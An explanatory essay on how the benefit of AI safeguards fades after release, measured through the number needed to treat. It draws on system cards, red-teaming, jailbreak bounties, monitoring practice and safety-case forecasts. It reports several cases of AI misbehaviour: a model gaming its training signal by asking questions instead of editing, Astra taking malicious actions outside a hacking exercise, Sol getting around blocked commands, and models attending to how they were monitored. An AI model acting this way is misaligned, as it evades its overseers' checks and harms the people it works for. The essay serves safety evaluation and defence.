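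A test can miss a decline because it is too small or uses the wrong comparison. *ContinualDrive* (2026) used logs of real driving to repeatedly update models that plan a self-driving car's movements, then compared them with the version originally deployed. In simulations where the car's movements affected what happened next, the main tests found no measurable improvement from any method of updating. On a set of scenarios more than ten times as large, every final version evaluated did worse than the original. A standard measure of forgetting showed no detectable change because it compares the final model with its performance just after each round of learning, when the loss had already happened.

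The same problem could affect a safeguard that gets slightly worse with each update. Suppose a filter misses 1% of attacks, and each update raises that rate by 0.1 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference after one update, the developer would need to test each version on about 163,000 attack prompts. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, every update is likely to pass. After 50 updates, which would take about ten days at Composer's fastest pace, the filter misses 6% of attacks. Detecting the difference between that version and the original would take only about 210 prompts for each.

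Tests also cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because its training did not penalise it for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that it was making fewer edits, and changed the training signal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a model which learns continuously may learn from the tests. A developer can keep its own test sessions out of the training data, but would find it harder to exclude sessions by outside testers who look like ordinary users.

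Whether a changed model is re-tested also depends on who changed it. Fraser and colleagues suspect that most well-meaning developers who fine-tune a model don't know that its safety may have declined. The company that made the original model can't test a version it never sees, and the developer who fine-tuned it may have neither the harmful test prompts nor an unprotected version for comparison.

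Restricting updates could reduce the amount of testing needed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its evaluated state and automatically re-evaluating it if it exceeds the limit. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) proposes a mathematical version, which calculates a region of weight values where a guarantee holds and keeps every update inside it. The method is useful only if it can find a region larger than the original weights alone, since otherwise the model can't learn. The guarantee also covers only the properties the developer specified, under the conditions the developer had in mind.

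*In-Cell Learning* (2026) proposes a way for a model to update its weights while the released file stays the same. It aims to preserve the model's certification, since safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one particular file. Those approvals may still refer to the right file after an update, but a model that has learned something new can answer differently, so the old test results may no longer describe it.

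## When a single evaluation figure misleads

An old test result can still be accurate enough to use, depending on how quickly the safeguard's effect changes and how long people rely on the result. But a figure without a comparison or a baseline risk can mislead even when it is new.

### What recent system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards, published around the model's release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on September 3, 2026, the day the model came out. The card contains several kinds of safeguard results.

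| Result for GPT-6 Astra | Compared with no safeguard? | Baseline risk in real use? | Period of validity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a confirmation policy, 3.0% of office tasks had an unintended outcome | Yes, 3.4% | No | No |
| The model refused 97.3% of high-risk biology jailbreaks | No, only with older models | No | No |
| Hidden instructions hijacked the model in 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts | No, only with an older model | No | No |
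| Four outside firms found no serious jailbreak of the full system | No | No | No |

Only the first result is enough to calculate an NNT. The confirmation policy is a set of instructions that tell the model when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. In the older GPT-5.6 Sol, it cut unintended outcomes from 18.8% of tasks to 8.0%, an NNT of 9.3 tasks. In Astra the NNT is 250, because Astra causes fewer unintended outcomes without the policy and the policy prevents only 12% of them. Someone who measured the policy on Sol and assumed that it would prevent the same 57% of unintended outcomes in Astra would have expected an NNT of 51.

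These NNTs apply to test tasks that OpenAI deliberately made difficult. If one real task in 1,000 went wrong without the policy, and the policy prevented 57% of those failures, the NNT for Sol would be about 1,740. A difficult test therefore gives a higher failure rate and a lower (better) NNT than ordinary use would.

OpenAI ran the refusal test with its production classifiers switched off, while the outside firms attacked the system with all its safeguards on. Each test gives only half of a comparison, and because they used different attacks, subtracting one result from the other would be meaningless.

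Comparing Astra with older models can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the biology jailbreaks that Astra nearly always refused. But OpenAI had told attacker models to write prompts that got past its earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. A future set of prompts written to beat Astra could make Astra look just as weak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the equivalent figures for cyberattacks as 91.5% for Astra and 59% for Sol.

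The card also reports a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. The explicit rule had an NNT of about 9 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, so the NNT could differ in real use.

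Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes its tests as pre-deployment evaluations. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports cyberattack skills both with and without safeguards. The model was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most tests without safeguards, but about equal with them. The safeguards were therefore holding back more capability than before, which the results with safeguards alone would not have shown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released with two levels of safeguards, which allows a direct comparison.

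Developers also change safeguards between system cards. In August 2026, when Claude Fable 5 was already in use, Anthropic updated the safeguard that switches users to a less capable model after some biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut these switches by about 85% in testing. A pre-update estimate of how often users are switched would now be nearly seven times too high. The 85% figure doesn't measure whether the safeguard also stops fewer attacks.

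### Results with and without safeguards

Missing comparisons were more common in early 2025, when Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) published *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. A pre-mitigation evaluation tests a version of the model that refuses nothing, and a post-mitigation evaluation tests the model with its refusal training and filters. Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely published both. OpenAI did for its o1 model. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without defining the term, and Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards. Meta summarised its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence. In July 2025, the same researchers again reported, in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, that most companies published only one of the two. The 2026 cards include more comparisons but still lack them for many individual results.

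Bowen and colleagues illustrate their argument with four models. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they estimated each model's knowledge from multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. They then turned some of the questions into 39 openly dangerous requests and measured how often each model complied.

Multiplying the two results gives a rough NNT for each model's refusals. The calculation below assumes that a model is correct as often when it complies as it is on the multiple-choice questions. It uses 72% where Bowen and colleagues report accuracy of 70% to 75%, and 12% where they report compliance of 10% to 15%.

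| Model | Correct dangerous answers without refusals | With refusals | NNT (requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 36% | 2.8 |
| o1 | 72% | 9% | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 7% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 5% | 2.5 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro have similar NNTs, but GPT-4o gives about seven times as many correct dangerous answers. It would give more of these answers than Gemini if neither model refused, and its refusals prevent a smaller share of them. The figures are imprecise because multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses and 39 requests is a small sample. GPT-4o complied with half of those requests (95% interval roughly 34% to 66%).

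Even a pair of results can go out of date. Bowen and colleagues note that people keep inventing jailbreaks, so a test of the protected model gives only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause. Until the developer improves the safeguard, the measured risk reduction for a given baseline risk is therefore the most the safeguard could achieve, and the measured NNT is the lowest it could be.

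Bowen and colleagues also say that testing both a model's dangerous abilities and its refusals helps people plan for failed safeguards and for more capable models. They are replying to the view that one kind of test is enough. A developer might argue that a model is safe if it lacks dangerous abilities, whether or not it refuses, or if it reliably refuses, whatever its abilities. One test seems enough for a release decision if the evidence stays valid, but better tools can give a model abilities it lacked in testing, and a new jailbreak can end reliable refusal.

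### How large the error becomes

Suppose a test on release day finds that a safeguard prevents a fraction e₀ of harmful events, and the developer assumes that this will continue for t months. If the effect actually halves every h months, the baseline risk is a constant λ per month and events are rare, then

assumed benefit = e₀λt

actual benefit = e₀λ × (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/h)).

Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which the developer overstates the benefit:

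F = (t/h) × ln 2 / (1 − 2^(−t/h)).

The true NNT is higher than the assumed one by a factor that is the same for weak and strong safeguards, because the starting effect and the baseline risk cancel out. For the fading safeguard with a half-life of six months, the developer would expect an NNT of 93 over a year, but the actual figure is 171.

The error in the remaining harm does depend on the starting effect, e₀. The actual harm is (1 − e₀/F) / (1 − e₀) times the expected harm.

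| Time in half-lives | Benefit overstated by a factor of | Remaining harm understated by a factor of (safeguard starts at 90%) | Remaining harm understated by a factor of (safeguard starts at 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.09 | 1.7 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 3.5 | 29 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 5.1 | 46 |
| 4 | 2.96 | 7.0 | 67 |

On release day, ten times as much harm gets past the 90% safeguard as past the 99% one. Over two half-lives, the difference almost disappears: 51% of the baseline harm gets past the weaker safeguard and 46% gets past the stronger one. The fixed jailbreak detector's initial miss rate of 0.2% would have overstated the detector's benefit over the following nine months by only about 4%, but understated the number of jailbreaks it missed by a factor of about 21.

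If a safeguard's effect fades exponentially, its total protection never exceeds what it would provide in about 1.44 half-lives at its initial strength. With a half-life of six months, that is less than nine months of protection, however long the safeguard stays in place.

A single early figure misleads less if it already includes some of the decline. The malaria vaccine's 47% efficacy in young infants was an average over the first six months, and assuming 47% throughout would overstate the 18-month benefit by a factor of 1.7. If efficacy halved every six months, it would have started at about 65%, and assuming 65% throughout would overstate the benefit by a factor of 2.4. Most safeguard tests are more like a first-day measurement than a six-month average.

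Attackers can also end a safeguard's protection abruptly. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak after three months and the developer never fixes it, the safeguard delivers only a quarter of the benefit expected for the year, so the NNT is four times as high as expected.

When a safeguard improves, a single early figure understates its benefit. For the safeguard that starts at 50% and moves towards 95%, the release-day figure implies an NNT of 167 over a year, but the actual NNT is 104. This error is limited because no safeguard can prevent more than 100% of events. If a safeguard starts at 90%, its benefit can exceed the forecast by at most 11%, but if it fades, the amount by which the forecast overstates its benefit can grow indefinitely.

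### When one figure is enough

A single figure is most accurate over a short period. If a safeguard's effect has a half-life of six months, the release-day figure overstates the total benefit over about the first seven weeks by less than 10%. But if the safeguard initially prevents 90% of harm, the total remaining harm over the first six days is more than 10% above the forecast. So a test result that is recent enough for deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost can be too old for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

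Evaluating two safeguards on a single date can also be enough to choose between them, provided they fade at similar rates. But if one starts at 95% with a half-life of six months and the other at 85% with a half-life of 12 months, the second becomes stronger within two months. Two classifiers trained on the same data will probably fade at more similar rates than a classifier and a human reviewer.

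Results from a deliberately severe test can stay useful for longer. OpenAI let some of its red-teamers see Astra's reasoning and internal safeguard policies, which outside attackers can't. If testers with this advantage fail, less informed attackers will probably fail too, at least for a while. The test can't show how long that will last, and it provides little evidence of safety against a kind of attack that none of the testers tried.

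A single figure is least reliable when attackers adapt or the baseline risk rises. Even then, the release-day NNT may stay correct by coincidence. In the earlier example, a doubling baseline risk exactly offset the safeguard's declining effectiveness, so the NNT did not change, but the harm over the year was nearly 13 times the forecast.

### The case for one-time figures

One-time tests make models easy to compare. OpenAI reports results for its older models alongside Astra's on the same tests. Data from months of real use would reflect changes in users and attackers as well as the strength of the safeguard. These comparisons mostly work only within a single system card, because OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and data sets change, so scores from earlier cards generally aren't directly comparable. Anthropic also updated some tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to follow new threats and attacker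 behaviour.

Even a small change to a test can change the result. In the first version of the Astra card, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of runs. On a slightly updated test that OpenAI added less than three weeks later, it did so in 7.3%. Sol's rate of serious misbehaviour was steadier across two simulations of coding work, at 0.135% and 0.131%.

Cost is another argument for testing once. One part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming for Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip. That figure includes only the computation of the model under test. Repeating this work every month would be expensive. Rerunning a fixed set of prompts is much cheaper, but it mainly tests resistance to old attacks.

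If the half-life of the effect were ten years, a yearly test would overstate the benefit by less than 4%, and more frequent testing would add little. But a developer can't learn the half-life from one test, so cost supports infrequent testing only after there is evidence that the effect is stable.

Test results used to decide whether to release a model serve as a forecast, even if the developer doesn't call them one, because the decision depends on what will happen in the following months. OpenAI's leadership used an internal report based on such results to decide that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for launch. Developers can fairly reply to a charge of misreporting that they never claimed to be forecasting. OpenAI states that figures published at launch describe the versions it tested at the time, and it continues to monitor its models afterwards.

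In one case, OpenAI makes an explicit forecast. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and simulated how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would have continued them. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. If future tasks resembled the old ones, switching from Sol to Astra would prevent one such flag for every 1,390 tasks.

OpenAI treats this as an additional signal about internal use, not a direct measure of safety for outside customers. Its data suggest that tasks change. The models more often considered how they were being graded or monitored than in an earlier measurement, and OpenAI attributes the increase to a shift in the conversations.

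### Objections to the NNT itself

Some statisticians would avoid the NNT even with perfect data. In *Number needed to treat and number needed to harm are not the best way ...*, Hutton (2009) argues that the proposed methods for calculating the NNT's confidence intervals are wrong, and recommends reporting the baseline risk and the absolute risk reduction instead. *Number Needed to Treat*, a guide from the statistical software maker StatsDirect, notes that critics object mainly to the assumptions involved in turning a difference in rates into a number of individuals. It suggests that the risk reduction per 100 people may sometimes be preferable.

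The published rates for Astra's confirmation policy, 3.4% and 3.0%, are rounded, so the true difference between them could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. Rounding alone therefore allows an NNT from 200 to 333. The uncertainty is the same whether the result is given as a percentage-point difference or an NNT, but it looks much larger as an NNT.

Stating the time period answers a different objection, though it doesn't solve this problem. Argyropoulos calls dependence on time and baseline risk the major problem of both the NNT and the absolute risk reduction, so Hutton's alternative needs a stated period just as much. *Estimating the number needed to treat from continuous outcomes* gives an example from Wu and Kottke in which 20% of back-pain patients improve with one treatment and 10% with another after four weeks. After six months, 40% and 20% have improved. The absolute difference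 doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points, and the NNT falls from 10 to 5.

Hildebrandt and colleagues accept the mathematical objections to the NNT but consider them less important if it is only used to explain results to patients. Other researchers doubt that patients and doctors find it intuitive. For a safeguard, the best compromise is probably to do the statistics with the baseline risk and the absolute risk reduction over a stated period, and to convert the reduction to an NNT only when it is clearly above zero.

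An NNT also doesn't measure how many people an intervention reaches. In another of Wu and Kottke's examples, the NNT for preventing a death by lowering cholesterol in a whole country is about 1,000 times as high as the NNT for heart transplants. Yet lowering cholesterol would reduce the national death rate five times as much, because so few people are candidates for a transplant. Similarly, a filter with an NNT of 10,000 users would prevent 10,000 harmful events if it covered 100 million people, while human review with an NNT of 10 would prevent only 100 if it covered 1,000 suspicious accounts.

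## Measuring and reporting the effect after release

An NNT goes out of date unless someone measures the safeguard's effect again after release. The baseline risk is hard to measure because nobody can observe it directly once every user has the safeguard.

### Fixed tests and fresh attacks

The easiest way to track a safeguard is to rerun the same test prompts, as SecureBio does with its biology prompts. This can reveal unannounced updates but not weaknesses to new attacks. The score can rise while protection falls if developers train the safeguard on the test prompts or close copies of them.

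Fresh red-team tests can find new attacks, but the results depend on who is attacking and how hard they try. Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk and colleagues warn in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that red-teamers may get bored and stop looking for new attacks, which would make a safeguard look stronger over time. They suggest paying bonuses for success and dropping contractors who do much worse than the others. Long-running tests can also make a safeguard look weaker, because red-teamers eventually meet requests they have already had answered, and knowing the right answer helps them spot and correct the model's mistakes.

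Automation makes it easier to keep the effort constant. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that the company built and compared with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report ways past a safeguard. The comparison covered bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11, 2026. Anthropic wanted an internal method that found at least as much as all the bounty participants combined, and it reported in October that it had succeeded. A developer can run such a system with the same budget every month, although an automated attacker that never changes will eventually become another fixed test.

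Developers can separate changes in the attacks from changes in the safeguard by running old and new attacks against both the original safeguard and the current one. Suppose a developer keeps a copy of its January classifier and gets these results in June.

| Classifier | January attacks blocked | June attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| January version | 90% | 60% |
| June version | 95% | 80% |

The classifier's score on the fixed January test has risen from 90% to 95%, but its protection against current attacks has fallen from 90% to 80%. Without the updates, it would have fallen to 60%. If every unblocked attack succeeds, the updates prevent one more successful attack for every five attempted in June. The comparison is fair only if the red-teamers didn't tune the June attacks to beat one particular version.

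### Comparing groups of users

Tests with attack prompts can't show how many ordinary users a safeguard protects. A developer can measure this with a staggered rollout, switching the safeguard on for another randomly chosen quarter of users each month. In the third month, the first group has had it for two months, the third group has just received it and the fourth still lacks it. If the first group comes to harm more often than the third, the safeguard probably weakens as people gain experience with it. If both come to harm more often than the first group did at the start, the cause is more likely something that affects everyone, such as a new attack.

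A staggered rollout delays protection for some users but doesn't deny it to anyone. But the unprotected group disappears in the fourth month, so the rollout can't measure how much harm the safeguard prevents later in the year. Attackers may also keep opening accounts until they find one without the safeguard.

Leaving a random group without the safeguard for longer solves the first problem, but some people in that group will come to harm as a result. Suppose one in 1,000 users would come to harm each month without the safeguard, and the safeguard prevents 90% of these cases. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect within a month, the developer needs about 10,600 users in each group. About 11 of the unprotected users would come to harm, and the safeguard would have spared about ten of them.

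Withholding a safeguard from a comparison group is unethical if the harm is severe or irreversible and there is already good evidence that the safeguard works. It is also unethical if the harm falls on people outside the trial. A user might agree to try an assistant without its biological weapons filter, but can't consent for everyone a pathogen might infect. Withholding a safeguard is easier to defend if nobody knows whether it helps, the harm is minor and reversible, and the participants have agreed to take part.

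When it would be unethical to run a control group without the safeguard, the developer can still compare a new version of the safeguard with the old one, or have red-teamers test the unprotected model in a closed environment. The developer can use the red-team results to estimate what the model could do for an attacker, but not how many attackers there are.

A safeguard can also run silently, logging what it would have blocked without blocking it. The developer then learns how many false alarms to expect before they affect any user. But if no other safeguard is active, silent logging lets harmful answers through and raises the same ethical problem as an unprotected group, so it is best suited to testing a new version while an existing one protects users.

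Suppose the live classifier blocks 500 of a million exchanges, and a new version running silently would block 700, including 450 of the same ones. Reviewers need to check only the 300 exchanges on which the two versions disagree. They find 60 harmful exchanges among the 250 that only the new version would block, and 5 among the 50 that only the live version blocks. Switching versions would stop 55 more harmful exchanges per million, an NNT of about 18,200 exchanges.

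The true benefit is probably smaller, because some users would rephrase a blocked request and try again, which they have no reason to do when the classifier is silent. The comparison also can't reveal harmful exchanges that both versions miss.

### From red-team effort to a forecast

Measuring a decline is useful only if the developer can respond in time. Clymer and colleagues describe how a hypothetical developer could do this as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Their example concerns novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the expected harm from its assistant stays below a chosen threshold.

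Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps such a person would need help with. Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model). This produces a curve for each red-teamer that relates time spent to the number of requests fulfilled.

When the developer would have banned a red-teamer's account, it tells the red-teamer and adds a penalty to their recorded time. It doesn't ban the account, because constant bans would leave red-teamers less time to look for attacks. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and that time determines the size of the penalty. The developer then combines the curves into one estimate of the effort needed to evade the safeguards.

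A risk model converts this effort into expected harm. Experts estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed after a given time with the unprotected assistant, and how long people are willing to keep trying. If an attacker needs r requests and makes Q of them a day, the work takes r/Q days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another E(r) days, reaching the same chance of success takes

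r/Q + E(r) days.

Safeguards reduce the risk in this model because fewer people persist that long. The yearly risk is the share of attempts that succeed multiplied by the number of attempts a year and the damage from each success.

For example, suppose each attacker gets two requests answered a day. Suppose an attempt has no chance of success before 60 requests have been answered and a 10% chance after that, and that the number of people still trying halves every 30 days.

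| Situation | Days needed | Still trying by then | Attempts that succeed | NNT (attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 30 | 50% | 5.0% | |
| Safeguards add 90 days | 120 | 6% | 0.6% | 23 |
| New jailbreak cuts the delay to 10 days | 40 | 40% | 4.0% | 97 |

The jailbreak makes success more than six times as likely, even though the safeguards still delay every attacker by ten days.

The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, and keeps testing after release. Testing continues because new ways of evading safeguards will emerge and more people will try them, according to *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the work. Red-teamers can now spend months on an attack, search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets, as real attackers might. Clymer and colleagues favour continuous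 testing, perhaps through a bug bounty, because the risk between periodic tests is hard to estimate.

The developer also forecasts the risk one month ahead, so that it can act before the threshold is crossed. If the risk is at 80% of the threshold and growing by 15% a month, it will reach 92% after one month and 106% after two. A developer that needs one month to respond must start before the risk passes 87%, which leaves about two and a half weeks. A developer that needs two months is already late, because it should have started before the risk passed 76%. Clymer and colleagues stress that one month is an arbitrary stand-in for the time a developer needs to notice and correct a problem. The developer can respond by strengthening the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant.

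To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly appears and makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attempts take a long time. A month would be too slow if an attacker could cause large-scale harm within days, but Clymer and colleagues leave that case to future work.

The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse or when they start. A well-publicised jailbreak could attract many more people, which would leave the developer less than three months. Clymer and colleagues call the risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. Cautious estimates make the model less likely to understate the risk, but they also cause false alarms, which can burden companies.

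### Monitoring in practice

Real monitoring is much less developed than this example. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) summarise three workshops and a review of 87 papers in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), which they wrote for the US standards agency NIST. They found broad agreement that monitoring after release is necessary, but few established methods or shared terms. The document collects experts' views, so it doesn't measure how common each problem is.

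Several of the problems would directly affect an NNT. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and saw a need for thresholds that would trigger a review when performance deviates from the baseline. Reliable labels for what happened in real use are often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people try to improve their score on it. For example, a fixed test set tends to become less reliable when developers train against it.

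Late labels can hide a decline in a safeguard's performance. Suppose a safeguard lets through 10 harmful events in May and 20 in June, but reviewers have confirmed only half of the June events when the developer writes its report. Both months then appear to have 10 events. A developer can avoid this by waiting until the labels are nearly complete, or by using past delays to estimate how many are missing.

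Incident reports are an incomplete substitute. One workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and companies have little incentive to report their own failures. Outside evaluations could help, but participants noted that these are often done only once.

Computing overhead is another barrier, especially for long tasks done by AI agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts it at about 20% for OpenAI's new monitoring.

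Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question. Participants asked whether "continuous" should be taken literally, and whether a schedule or particular events should trigger a new evaluation. It is also unclear when a developer can stop re-evaluating an old model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) leaves out monitoring and review to keep the survey's scope manageable.

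If a safeguard's effect fades gradually, its half-life gives a rough guide to how often to test it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% of attacks blocked to 80%, a developer needs about 200 fresh attacks on each test date. If the half-life is six months, the effect falls that far in about one month, so monthly tests make sense. If the half-life is five years, the same fall takes about ten months, and differences between monthly tests of this size would mostly be due to chance. Scheduled tests can miss sudden changes, so a published jailbreak or a new model version should trigger a test immediately.

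### What triggers a new evaluation

Existing rules combine schedules with triggers, but most triggers concern new or more capable models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and enforcement is scheduled to begin a year later.

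According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow the code must go through its full risk management process before releasing a new model that poses systemic risks or significantly updating an existing one. The law firm BCLP says they must also carry out an assessment at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is concern that their safety framework is inadequate or that they are not following it. A yearly assessment alone would be too slow for a safeguard with a half-life of six months, which loses three quarters of its effect in a year. But companies must also track serious incidents, which could reveal a weakened safeguard earlier.

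Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a tighter schedule. Since version 3.0 took effect in February 2026, the company has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's models as of a stated date, no more than 30 days before publication. It describes the safeguards in place and how well they work, and assesses the "remaining absolute risk". It must also describe noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous report.

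A report's figures could be about seven months old before the next report replaces them. In that time, a safeguard that starts out preventing 90% of harm, with a half-life of six months, would fall to preventing 40%.

Anthropic also publishes an analysis between regular reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days for an internal model that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A new jailbreak for an existing model does not trigger this requirement. Anthropic does commit to continually testing its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, through red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence, so it may learn that they have become less effective long before the public does. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency but notes that the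 reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

Evaluating more often can also lower the quality of the evaluations. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its evaluations of dangerous capabilities from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) explains that the most recent round at that time had finished three days late because its teams were improving their methods, and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. Automated tests of a safeguard are easier to repeat than these evaluations, so they need not follow the same interval.

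Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards they require. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it had. New evidence, rather than a fixed schedule, prompted this reassessment, which led to stronger safeguards before release.

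OpenAI would also like to require structured safety documentation before a company continues any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as a goal, not as current practice. Documentation tied to training runs would catch changes in a model's abilities, but not attacks that people discover after release.

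### A model report

A useful public report on a safeguard can be short. In the invented example below, an AI agent manages files, and a classifier blocks deletions that the user didn't ask for. Leaving half the participants without the classifier for a year is defensible because they are volunteers and backups can restore every file.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Follow-up | November 1, 2025 (release) to October 31, 2026 |
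| Publication | November 10, 2026 |
| Unit | One user account, followed from the release date |
| Event | The account's first unwanted deletion |
| Comparison | The same agent without the classifier; 10,000 randomly assigned accounts in each group |
| Missing data | 2% of remaining accounts in each group closed each month; Kaplan–Meier estimates allow for this |
| Changes | Classifier retrained on May 1; new version of the agent on July 1 |
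| Do not use after | December 31, 2026, or the next change to the agent or classifier, if earlier |

The results include the cumulative NNT for judging the whole year and the current-period NNT for decisions about the next month, along with the risks used to calculate them. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Measure | Month 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk since release | 1.0% | 5.9% | 13.1% |
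| Residual risk since release | 0.1% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Cumulative NNT | 111 (91 to 144) | 23 (20 to 26) | 11 (10 to 12) |
| Baseline risk in that month | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Residual risk in that month | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Current-period NNT | 111 (91 to 144) | 167 (118 to 284) | 111 (81 to 176) |

The current-period NNT is the same in months 1 and 12, although the residual risk is six times as high in month 12. The classifier prevented 90% of unwanted deletions in month 1 and only 60% in month 12, but the NNT stayed the same because the new version of the agent had made such deletions more common. Only 13% of the unprotected accounts had an unwanted deletion during the year, so the early loss of the most vulnerable accounts probably explains little of the decline in the classifier's effectiveness.

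The company also ran a silent copy of the old classifier after the May update. In May, the old version would have allowed an unwanted deletion in 0.46% of accounts, compared with 0.15% for the retrained one. Retraining therefore had an NNT of about 323 accounts for that month, which is the figure to weigh against the cost of retraining again.

The intervals account only for chance variation. Volunteers may be more careful than other users, so the baseline risk may be higher in ordinary use. Some people may also never notice that a file is missing, which would make the risk look too low in both groups.

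The expiry date is based on the monthly residual risk, which has risen by about 0.05 percentage points a month since July. The company decided in advance to retire its figures once the residual risk was likely to be a quarter higher than reported. At the current pace, the risk will rise from 0.60% in October to 0.75% in January, so the figures expire at the end of December. The trend is uncertain, since the 95% interval for October alone runs from about 0.4% to 0.8%, and the company could reasonably choose an earlier date. If the agent learned continuously from its users, the figures might be out of date before the company published them.
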